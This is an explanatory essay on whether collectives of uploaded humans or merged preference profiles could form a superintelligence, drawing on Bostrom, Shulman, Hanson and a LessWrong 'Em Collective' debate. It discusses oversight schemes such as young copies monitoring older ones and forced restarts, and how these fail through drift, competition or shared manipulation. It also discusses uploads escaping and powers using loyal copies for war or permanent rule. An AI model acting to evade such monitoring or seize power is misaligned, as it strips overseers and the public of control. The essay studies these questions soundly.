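# Could a collective of uploaded humans be a superintelligence? Focus, multitasking and the aggregation of human preferences

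## Uploads, preference profiles and collective superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human beings at almost every kind of thinking. Most writers picture an artificial program with no person inside it. Fewer consider building one out of people, either by copying human minds into computers and running very many of them together, or by recording each person's preferences and merging the records into a single decision-maker. Both schemes raise the questions of whether many human minds, run or modelled together, could do what people expect of a superintelligence, and whose goals the result would serve.

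A superintelligence made of uploaded people is appealing partly because it would start out with human wants, whereas the designers of a new kind of mind would have to supply them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay that opposes the research, still grants that a copied human mind would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities; an aligned machine pursues goals that people would endorse.) Those qualifiers matter because a copied person has that person's goals, and the same essay describes such a person as very powerful and disconnected from humanity. A large crowd of copied people would not obviously do better.

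### Uploads and preference profiles

An upload, which some authors call an emulation or an "em", is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, uses "emulation" in a strict sense that goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Nobody yet knows which level is enough. It might be enough to model neurons and their connections, or the model might have to go down to individual molecules.

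Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns to imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference arises because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

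A preference profile is a record or model of what one person prefers, which predicts that person's choices without running the person's mind. In the terms above it is a simulation, and a narrow one. Suppose that a town has to choose between two plans for a flood barrier. Ten thousand profiles could predict the vote. Ten thousand uploads could hold the vote, and a few of them might also notice that both plans fail in an easterly storm and spend a month drawing up a third. An upload can work on a problem that nobody has put to it before, whereas a profile only predicts choices. (A profile that runs on a capable language model may come up with a third plan too, but then the engineering comes from the language model's general training and the person's record contributes only the taste.)

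*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction between the wisdom of crowds, which pools independent judgements, often by averaging them, and collective intelligence, which groups achieve by collaborating. Preference profiles can supply judgements to pool, but collaboration requires members who can read each other's work and change their minds, so it needs something like uploads.

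It also needs uploads that keep behaving like humans for months or years, because hard problems take that long and the people who solve them learn a good deal along the way. The essay against emulation research defines its subject as a program that behaves "truly as a human" over long timescales, which excludes a model that tracks a brain faithfully for a few seconds and then drifts.

### How far brain emulation has come

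As of 2026, nobody has uploaded a human being or even emulated a mouse. The most advanced work is on worms, flies and fish larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three abilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model built from both.

Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for several adult fruit flies, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording lags behind, and no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Worm models reproduce specific behaviours, and fly models reproduce the dynamics of known circuits. Large computing clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain,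 but with simplified neurons. The leading worm model keeps its connection strengths fixed, so it cannot learn, which a collective of researchers would need to do.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the automated tracing. He expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, if emulation first succeeds on a brain of under a million neurons, and he allows an error of 20 to 50 years on the human date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists uploading human brains among the feats that even a superintelligence might not manage. Collectives of uploads are therefore thought experiments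 for now, though a survey or a diary can already provide a crude preference profile.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes all three definitions.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a single upload on fast hardware. According to a passage of the book that Chen (2023) reproduces in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an upload running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

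A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. The book compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, which the animals could not close however much extra time they had.

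To count as a superintelligence, a collective of people would have to beat the best existing collectives at nearly everything, because Bostrom's phrase "any current cognitive system" includes companies, universities and governments. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses this reading of Bostrom and concludes that corporations fall short. Genewein and colleagues set much the same standard, describing superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans, and they list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to it. A critic might add that somebody has to decide which domains count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" always mixes description with a judgement about which behaviour is desirable, and that judgement would determine whether a collective that excels at engineering but fails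 at diplomacy qualifies.

Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A collective benefits from its numbers only when somebody can divide the task into pieces that members work on at the same time, and communication between them takes time and effort. The guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It considers the counterexample that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but sets it aside because a single fast system could take up varied approaches one after another. That reply seems too hasty for uploads, because a fast upload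 is still one person, with one education and one set of blind spots, which extra time may not remove.

Bostrom also sorts collectives by how closely their members connect. In a loosely integrated collective, separate minds talk, write and trade, as the members of a company or a scientific field do now. As integration increases, the collective gradually becomes one large mind. Present-day organisations are far from that point, and the reading guide gives an example. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react about as fast as any individual would. The company as a whole did its thinking months or years earlier, when it designed the procedures and put the employee there, and it does no new thinking during the theft.

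A society of uploads would also start out loosely integrated, since each upload would have its own memories and tell the others what it had found. Software might allow tighter integration. Bostrom lists shared memories among the advantages of digital minds, but only for some forms of AI, and uploads would inherit brains that did not evolve to share memories. An agent made by merging preference profiles does not fit well on the scale from loose to tight integration, because it would have a single set of goals from the start and no members who think.

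### When a group counts as one agent

Asking what a collective wants assumes that it has goals. A group agent is a group whose beliefs and goals are consistent enough for others to treat it as one decision-maker. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this into a behavioural test, under which a group is a collective agent if what it does can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The group does not need a leader (an improvising jazz band has none), and its members do not need to share an objective.

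On its own, every object would pass the test, because an observer can call any object rational by supposing that it is indifferent between all outcomes. That supposition makes no predictions, so no behavior can contradict it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two situations.

Their worked example is a country that votes on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen's welfare follows a simple formula:

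U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Here q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d are numbers that differ from citizen to citizen. Pollution brings a citizen some benefit (a) and a drawback that grows with the amount (b), and everybody's pollution together does harm (d). Suppose an observer ignores the individual citizens and writes one formula of the same form for the whole country. The observer can test whether this is legitimate by changing what the citizens want, for instance with a tax that lowers a for some of them, then having them vote again and comparing the result with the formula's prediction.

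The simulation covered five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, under three voting rules. The baseline prediction was that nothing would change.

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report what each level of pollution is worth to them, the level with the highest total wins, and citizens pay for any loss that their reports impose on others. Treating countries as agents cut the prediction error by 95.0 percent.
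- Under median voting, where the middle preference wins, it cut the error by 88.6 percent.
- Under a random dictator, where chance picks the citizen who decides, the predictions were 9.3 percent worse than the baseline.

The same citizens with the same wants can therefore form an agent under one rule but not under another. The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept, and its strongest result is partly due to the set-up. The sum of many citizens' formulas has the same shape as each of them, so the country's formula was bound to fit well. A country in which one fixed citizen always decides would fit perfectly, because its formula would be that citizen's. A group that passes the test therefore has a goal, but the goal may not do justice to its members.

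A group can even have a goal that no part of it has. The paper's example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The critic tries only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks whatever action the critic rates highest. Neither part has the goal of getting reward, but together they behave just like a single agent that maximises reward.

Agency in this sense is separate from consciousness. The test treats the group as a black box, so it cannot settle whether there is any experience inside. A country can pass without anyone supposing that it is conscious, while a thousand uploads can fail because they pursue different goals, even if each of them is conscious. The brain emulation survey leaves aside the question of whether uploads can be conscious.

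### Competence and aggregation

The competence problem is whether a collective can concentrate on a hard question and answer it. The aggregation problem is whether its members' preferences can be combined into one set of goals that somebody could defend to those members. A collective can solve either problem without solving the other.

Ten thousand average physicists working before general relativity, all wanting only a better theory of gravity, would have no conflicting preferences to aggregate. AISafety.info judges that they would probably still fail where Einstein succeeded, because he was thinking on a qualitatively higher level and the work does not divide into ten thousand average-sized pieces. Nobody has run the experiment, but the judgement is plausible.

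Suppose five hundred uploaded medical researchers could cure either malaria or Alzheimer's disease within a year, but have the means for only one. Three hundred slightly prefer malaria, and two hundred care intensely about Alzheimer's. A majority vote picks malaria, but a rule that weighs how strongly people feel may well pick Alzheimer's. Either rule gives the group a clear goal and would let an outsider treat it as one agent. But the researchers may disagree about which rule is right, and they can't settle that with medical skill. With three diseases on the list, majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which the first disease beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

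Preference profiles face only the aggregation problem, because they do no work. Uploads also face the problem of focus and multitasking. Filling the collective with copies of one person would reduce the aggregation problem, since the copies would presumably start with the same preferences. Shulman observes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that uploads are software, so copying them would be cheap (though running them might not be), and that the copies would begin to diverge once they existed.

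## Many copies of one uploaded person

The simplest collective of uploads consists of many copies of one person. Somebody scans the brain of a capable, well-meaning person, starts a very large number of copies, and has them work together. The copies begin with the same memories, skills and wishes, so they come as close to sharing a single set of goals as any group of uploads could. The outcome then depends on how good those goals are and whether the copies keep them.

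### The Em Collective

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (2025), uses such a collective to attack a claim about AI. Its author is an employee of the European AI Office who writes in a personal capacity and whom commenters call David. "IABIED" is short for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. The book claims that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. David wanted a counterexample. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

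1. Some of his friends are smart and good at working in large teams. Billions of uploads made from them, running at 100 times human speed, would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military work. He calls this an Em Collective.
2. Some of the same friends are reasonable and benevolent enough that their Em Collective would probably not kill everyone.
3. With techniques like today's, developers could probably make AI systems about as smart, cooperative and benevolent as those friends, for years at a time under normal conditions.
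4. Billions of copies of such a system would be a superintelligence that probably does not kill everyone.

The uploads serve only as a comparison, since uploading is not a current technique. But the first two steps make claims about uploaded people, and those claims can be judged separately from the AI systems in the other two steps.

The first step relies on the amount of work the copies could do. A billion copies at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion person-years of work per calendar year, while everyone now alive could do about eight billion. Speed also helps with serial work, where each step depends on the one before, because a single copy could do a century of thinking every year. David expects centuries of scientific progress within years, citing how far ordinary people have come in the last few centuries just by working together. That is good evidence for science and engineering,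 but weaker evidence for a crowd of copies, because the people who made that progress were all different.

One commenter replied that the scheme only gets safe human work done sooner, and that humanity could instead pause AI development and have N very smart people do the same work over 10¹¹/N years. The arithmetic is right, but a team of 10,000 would need ten million years.

The second step needs more support, since a mind that starts out benevolent may not stay so. David proposes rules that the uploads could adopt. Every copy shuts down after twenty subjective years, meaning years as the copy experiences them. At any moment, most copies have been running for less than one subjective year, so most remain very similar to the original person. A young copy monitors each older one. The copies also agree to avoid competition that would lower their standards. At 100 times human speed, a twenty-year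 career lasts about ten calendar weeks, and a copy's first year takes less than four days. David grants that the rules have drawbacks, but billions of smart people working for twenty years each would still be very powerful.

A critic might say that billions of separate minds are not a superintelligence, because the book's definition speaks of "a mind". David calls this "an annoying semantic argument". AI developers already run many instances of a model in parallel on one problem, so the line between one entity and several is blurry. If a big computer answered all our questions and built nanomachines, he would call it a superintelligence even if it had many parts inside. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence supports him, since it depends only on how well the whole system performs. The reply works for questions about ability, but whether the collective has one set of goals depends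 on how the copies behave towards each other.

### Superorganisms

Shulman had analyzed the same kind of collective using economics fifteen years earlier. He argued that uploads that did not mind being deleted would do best in a competitive market.

A human worker's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and it stops during sleep. The owner of an upload could save its state regularly and find out when it worked best. For each short job, the owner would start a copy from that peak state, let it do the job, delete it, and give the computing power to a fresh copy for the next job. Some jobs outlast the peak, for instance because the worker has to study the subject first. One copy could then do the studying, the owner would save it again, and copies of the newly trained state would each do a small part of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold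 on tasks that take less than about an hour.

Deletion also makes large experiments possible. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could also try changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or neurosurgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so this research would be practical only for an owner who was free to delete the failures.

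The same method would produce workers with known motives. Examiners could put copies of one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software as it ran. Every later copy of that state would start with the motives they had found. Experience would eventually change those motives, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before it had changed much.

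Uploads who care mainly about their own survival would refuse these terms and try to escape. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If owners can copy workers freely, they will keep doing so until wages fall to the price of the hardware the workers run on. Even a modestly more productive lineage can then outbid the others for computing time, and self-concerned uploads can no longer afford to exist. A superorganism that had bred a better worker would not need patents to protect it, because copies who shared its aims would avoid multiplying so fast that they drove down their own price.

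Shulman doubts that a government ban on all this would last. An economy of uploads might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that did not. He also thinks that superorganisms would be more willing to fight. Suppose that two powers can each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. For people who value their own lives, this is a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would lose members that it could replace as soon as it had new hardware, and it already deletes and replaces members every day.

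A state could also staff its whole army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one saved mind, with perhaps one such officer for every other resident, and replace each officer with a fresh copy before its loyalties shifted. Shulman notes that this could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but could equally well make a totalitarian state permanent. Two countries that distrust each other could use copies in joint inspection teams. If they regularly reset the inspectors to their saved versions, neither country would need to fear that inspectors would carry its secrets home.

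Shulman and David both rely on restarting people from a saved state, though on very different timescales. A worker who lasts an hour has almost no time to change, but cannot learn anything that takes longer unless the owner saves the worker again, and each new saved state is a slightly different person. A worker who lasts twenty years has time to master a field, but may also change their mind about what matters.

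### Shared aims and shared blind spots

Copying one person removes most of the disagreement that makes a group hard to govern. The five hundred uploaded medical researchers in the earlier example might split over whether to cure malaria or Alzheimer's disease, but five hundred fresh copies of one researcher would all want to cure the same disease, and equally strongly. Majority voting would then give the same answer as rules that weigh strength of feeling, and the group's preferences would be cyclic only if the researcher's own were. An outsider could predict what the group does by treating it as one agent with that researcher's goals.

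Wishes about oneself are an exception. If every copy wants its own survival, or wants the one interesting job for itself, the copies have identical characters but opposed interests. A superorganism therefore needs members who are willing to sacrifice themselves, as well as being alike. Shulman gives a reason to think such members might come about. Suppose an upload, A, will be copied into B and C, and cares about both equally. A will get more of what it wants if B and C care about each other as much as themselves, so A has a motive to accept training that makes them do so.

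Agreement among copies is poor evidence that they are right, however. A commenter on David's post objected that identical minds share the same blind spots and biases, so that even a perfectly well-intentioned collective could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. The ordinary statistics of averaging shows how much this matters. Suppose that n people estimate some quantity, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

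σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as the group grows. If ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below ρσ², so the group is never more accurate than 1/ρ independent people. At a ρ of 0.5, for example, a billion copies are no more accurate than two independent people. Nobody has measured ρ for uploads, and it would surely vary by task. It might be low for arithmetic slips, which a fresh attempt usually catches, and close to 1 for an assumption the original person never questioned.

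This also limits what young copies can do as guards. A young copy may well notice that an older one has become callous or strange, because it remembers what they were like at the start, but it will not notice a fault they both had then.

The collective could lower ρ somewhat by giving its members different educations and different work, and it could keep consulting the billions of biological people who are not copies of anybody. It could also include uploads of more than one person. *Superorganism* (Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, 2012) allows for this by defining a superorganism of uploads as either many copies of one scan or scans of many individuals. But different people have different aims, so each addition that reduces the shared blind spots also brings back some of the disagreement that copying was supposed to remove.

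The choice of the original person therefore matters enormously. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) makes this point about the first upload, which would start with the original's values, memories and personality. Several commenters on David's post doubted that anybody could make the choice well. One commenter couldn't think of anyone to trust with that much power. Another observed that people who want power often make themselves look safe to get it, and that even a kind person finds it hard to think clearly about decisions that lead to deaths. Someone suggested choosing a person who is deeply afraid of a lack of diversity and would rush to bring in other people's values. Someone replied that no human would be up to it. I think the suggestion has more merit than that reply allows, because such a person would at least treat the collective as temporary.

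### Drift, power and philosophical problems

Even a well-chosen person may change, and restarting copies from a saved state only partly solves that problem. Each copy starts close to the original, but it still inherits documents, customs and arguments from earlier generations of copies. The commenter plex expects ideas to spread through such a population in extreme ways, because a society of billions of near-identical minds is far from anything the original person lived in. Another commenter pointed out that a text which manipulates one fresh copy of an AI system will probably manipulate all of them, and the same would hold for uploads from one saved state.

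The commenter J Bostock offered some evidence from language models, which tend to wander off into talk of "spirals and candles and the void" when left to talk to each other for a long time. David replied that those conversations have no structure, and that fresh instances which read only the last few messages might keep them on course. He proposed this as an experiment, but nobody in the thread reported having tried it. The evidence applies mostly to David's AI systems, since people who talk for weeks do not usually drift into such topics. Another view in the discussion was that uploads would probably keep to a morality that humans could roughly endorse, because they would be the same kind of thing as humans.

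Competition is harder to deal with. If some copies come to think that they should multiply more than others, they will, and their outlook will spread. One commenter accepted that frequent restarts could prevent this, but argued that a rival who skipped them would be more effective and would win. Shulman, by contrast, argues that restarting workers from a peak state makes them more productive. Both can be right, because restarts help with short tasks but hurt work that depends on years of accumulated experience. A collective that does frontier research would therefore be under pressure to restart its copies less often.

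Shulman himself does not expect stable copies to guarantee stable values. Competition determines which saved state gets copied next, and if an alteration raises output but risks insanity or changed values, the lineages that accept the risk may crowd out those that refuse it. He concludes that uploads would need global coordination to avoid this, and that people should select and test early uploads for benevolence. David's argument therefore depends largely on the rule he describes most briefly, the agreement among copies not to race each other.

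A person who hasn't changed can also behave differently because the situation is new. Nobody has ever been in charge of the world together with a billion copies of himself, so a lifetime of decent behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how he would act. A young copy might see nothing wrong until it held the same power, and then reason just as the older ones did. David feels confident that an army of his own uploads would not kill all humans, but this is an intuition he has no way to test. He concedes that rule by one person's copies might be "suboptimal and undemocratic", but he thinks it would not kill everyone and, with the right person as the original, would not turn out especially badly. He says that all his steps in the AI version seem likely and that failure is less than 90 percent probable, but he calls an actual attempt deeply irresponsible.

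He also concedes that vast numbers of copies may not help with some tasks. His example is introspecting on one's own goals, at which the collective might do worse than some especially reflective humans. David considers this a small exception, because the book's definition requires superiority at *almost* every task. That is fair as a point about the definition, but the concession is more serious if the collective has to decide what its goals should be. No experiment can show how much future people should count, or which aggregation rule is fair. A philosopher stuck on such a question often makes progress by arguing with someone who rejects a premise that seemed obvious, and a billion copies have no such person among them. They could partly make up for this, because they would have a great deal of time and could read and talk to everybody else.

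The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Yudkowsky and Soares are associated, makes a related argument about giving the alignment problem to a collective of AI systems. It says the systems would either be too philosophically confused to solve the problem or be good enough at introspection to stop being safe. David doubts this, and adds that, according to MIRI, humans are making almost no progress on alignment, so a collective could fail to solve the problem and still do better than humanity.

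### What the copies would cost to run

A 2026 post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one upload running at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work. The number is this high because of memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A straightforward simulation would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, though almost nothing happens in most of those updates. The estimate assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This saves most of the computation, but the program still has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. That takes about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The lower figures assume that the program can leave out the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has yet confirmed.

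*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the maximum speed of the simulation at about five times human speed, whereas David assumed a hundred. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. Computing a step takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, they have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the computing alone takes.

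The post takes 20,000 chips per upload as its central figure, and it projects a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. For a billion uploads the sum is:

10⁹ uploads × 2 × 10⁴ chips = 2 × 10¹³ chips

2 × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10⁷) = 5 × 10⁵

A billion uploads would need about 500,000 times as many AI chips as exist in the world. The existing chips could run 2,000 uploads, which would do the work of 10,000 people if they ran at five times human speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each upload would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker.

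These figures are rough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* attributes its ideas and main text to its author, but attributes its appendices, which contain the detailed chip calculation, mostly to the AI model Claude. No published benchmark covers the traffic of signals between so many chips. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a billion uploads would still need 5,000 times the projected stock of chips.

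Better hardware and programs could eventually close the gap. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, it would take about 19 years to grow 500,000-fold. A more efficient simulation might narrow the gap much more. The post cites a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, from Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and a single H100 can perform about that many in the arithmetic that AI models use. At one chip per upload, a billion uploads would need only 25 times the 2026 stock. However, Carlsmith estimated the computing power sufficient to match a brain's abilities, and a program can do that without being any particular person.

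That distinction matters because the scheme depends on trusting a particular person. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sleep deprivation or a small genetic difference can affect memory and thinking. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an upload whose synapses learn by slightly wrong rules might resemble somebody on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament, and a worse error might produce someone effectively drunk or insane. Every copy would inherit the mistake, so a shortcut that makes uploads cheap enough to run by the billion could remove the reason for choosing this person.

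So an Em Collective will not be possible in the near future, especially since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. This calculation does not affect David's first two steps, which describe what such a collective would be like if it existed. But it weakens Shulman's forecast, which assumes that uploads will be the cheapest workers available. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, and if those instances can do the same jobs, no lineage of uploads will earn enough to pay for its hardware.

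### Switching copies off

David's safeguards would end an enormous number of lives, if switching off a copy ends a life. Suppose the collective has a billion members, half of them in their first subjective year and the rest spread evenly between the ages of one and twenty. About 500 million copies would then start every subjective year, and only about 26 million would continue past their first year. At 100 times human speed, the collective would switch off about 50 billion copies in a calendar year.

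Whether this harms anyone depends partly on whether uploads are conscious. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a working emulation of a human brain need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original. Asking the copies would not settle whether they are conscious, since an accurate copy of someone who believes he is conscious would say so either way.

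A similar difficulty came up in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival. The practitioners disagreed about whether emulation would count as revival. One wrote that "Identity is as identity does" and that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would by definition stay enthusiastic. According to the survey, some supporters of emulation believe that any branch is immediately a distinct person and that ending it is a death.

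Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit for a gentler view. Parfit held that Relation R, rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, and overlapping chains of such connections, provided they have the right kind of cause. On this view, a person who steps into a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, keeps everything that matters. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the answer that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the answer that the person dies. Someone with Parfit's view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking.

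However, the survey question concerned a single successor, and Shulman acknowledges that a fresh copy is more like a sibling. It starts from the saved state and inherits nothing from the copy it replaces. Relation R also comes in degrees. Under Shulman's scheme, a worker deleted after an hour loses only that hour, whereas under David's, a copy that stops after twenty years loses two decades of memories, friendships and unfinished projects, none of which the saved state contains. By Parfit's standard that is close to an ordinary death, so David's rules would cause far fewer deletions than Shulman's hour-long jobs, but each would be much worse.

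Members might consent for reasons unrelated to Parfit. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would give her life for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. But their owners would have selected them for this willingness and, in his account, could strengthen it by psychological training. Consent counts for less when the person who benefits from it has produced it. The consent would also come from the original, or from a copy at the start of its run, and a copy in its nineteenth year might feel differently. If the rules let that copy refuse, the safeguard fails in the cases where a copy's values have changed most.

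Bradley and Saad (2025) describe the general form of this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. A morally acceptable course of AI development has to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. For uploads, part of the conflict might have a practical remedy. David's rule requires only that copies be turned off, so a collective could save each copy's final state and restart it later, once it was safe. A copy that is eventually restarted has not died, though the saved states would take up a great deal of storage.

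## The objection that a society of uploads would lack focus

Copies of one person share that person's blind spots, and the obvious remedy is to upload many different people, who would bring different educations and hunches about where to find an answer. But they would also have different ambitions, jobs and grudges. The objection is that such a group, however large and fast, may never concentrate on one hard problem as a single powerful mind could.

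### Hanson's economy and Hall's box

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early and detailed description of a society of uploads in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in the magazine Extropy (1994). He assumes that computers match the power of a human brain well before anybody understands intelligence well enough to program it. In his scenario, engineers therefore copy brains without knowing how they work. Uploads can earn wages, so investors lend them money for hardware and copies.

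Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around. She agrees to a copy whenever the copy could repay the loan on its hardware and still find its life worth living. If even a few lawyers reason this way, copying will push the wage for contract law down to about the lowest any of them will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers will be copies of one woman. The same happens in other trades with copies of other people. If scanning a brain stays expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, so this society could be much less varied than its size suggests. Hanson expects this sameness to be a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity.

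In Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and most ems live in a few hot, dense cities. Most are short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, that exist to do one task. What the ems work on depends on wages and loans, and nobody plans it.

The other proposal is smaller and simpler. It comes from *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a Foresight Institute blog post probably written by the engineer J. Storrs Hall. The philosopher David Chalmers had dismissed brain emulation as a route to superintelligence, on the grounds that it yields only one human brain's worth of intelligence. Hall replies that human societies already show what many such brains can do. He suggests putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, running them at the highest possible clock speed, giving them whatever communication channels they need and letting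 them act freely. They could try different ways of organising themselves, and could have children and teach them. As evidence, he cites the scientific community, which he says has grown exponentially in knowledge and capability over the past 500 years, although every scientist had an ordinary brain.

Genewein and colleagues would want a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts do 100,000 person-years of work in a decade. A thousand uploads running at 100 times human speed would do as much in one calendar year, so Hall's box could meet the low end of this standard in volume of work. The objection is that all this work might never produce an answer.

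### Three ways to lose focus

Nobody seems to have made this objection to uploads at length. Critics have mostly used it against the idea that corporations are already superintelligent. Their arguments apply fairly well to uploads, which, like employees, are separate human minds that have to talk to one another. The objection as reconstructed here consists of three complaints: the members work on too many different problems, nobody can hold the whole of a hard problem in mind, and politics uses up the effort.

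People tend to scatter their efforts. The Foresight Institute's *The Software of Civilization*, another blog post, argues that a program would do better AI research if it were not modelled on the human mind. It would have no personal or ego concerns to distract it, and it would never have to decide "what it wanted to do next", because all its motivation would come from outside. Uploads would have to decide, and they might have good reasons not to choose the hard problem. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites the economist Mancur Olson's analysis of public goods, which benefit everybody and cannot be withheld from those who did not help produce them. Each member of a large group makes a negligible difference to whether the good is produced, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. A better theory of gravity is a public good,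 while a well-drafted contract has a paying client, so an economy of uploads might well have many lawyers and too few physicists.

The objection about holding a whole problem in mind concerns people who already agree on what to do. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, observes that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one group can work on the wing while another works on the landing gear. Business strategy is harder to divide up, and corporations often act less shrewdly than their smartest employee. The article suggests that some problems need "one BIG brain using high internal bandwidth", whereas a company can only hire more people with ordinary brains and have them talk to each other.

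Sotala suggests that the largest shortcoming of organisations may be that they lose efficiency as they grow and that small interest groups inside them can hijack their goals. Uploads, he adds, might cooperate no better than people do today. Shulman argued that copies with identical motives might avoid these problems, but a society of different people would lack that advantage.

### One mind and many tasks

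A natural reply to the objection that a society of uploads would lack focus is that capable minds can multitask. This reply is also a reconstruction, and it needs care because individual human minds cannot multitask.

In a typical dual-task experiment, a volunteer presses a key to show whether a tone was high or low, and says aloud which letter appeared on a screen. Either task alone takes well under a second. When the letter appears very soon after the tone, the spoken answer is delayed, roughly as if it had to wait until the volunteer had chosen the key. Practice shortens the delay, and some pairs of tasks interfere much less than others. In related experiments, people alternate between two easy tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and whether a letter is a vowel. They are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch, even when they know it is coming and have time to prepare.

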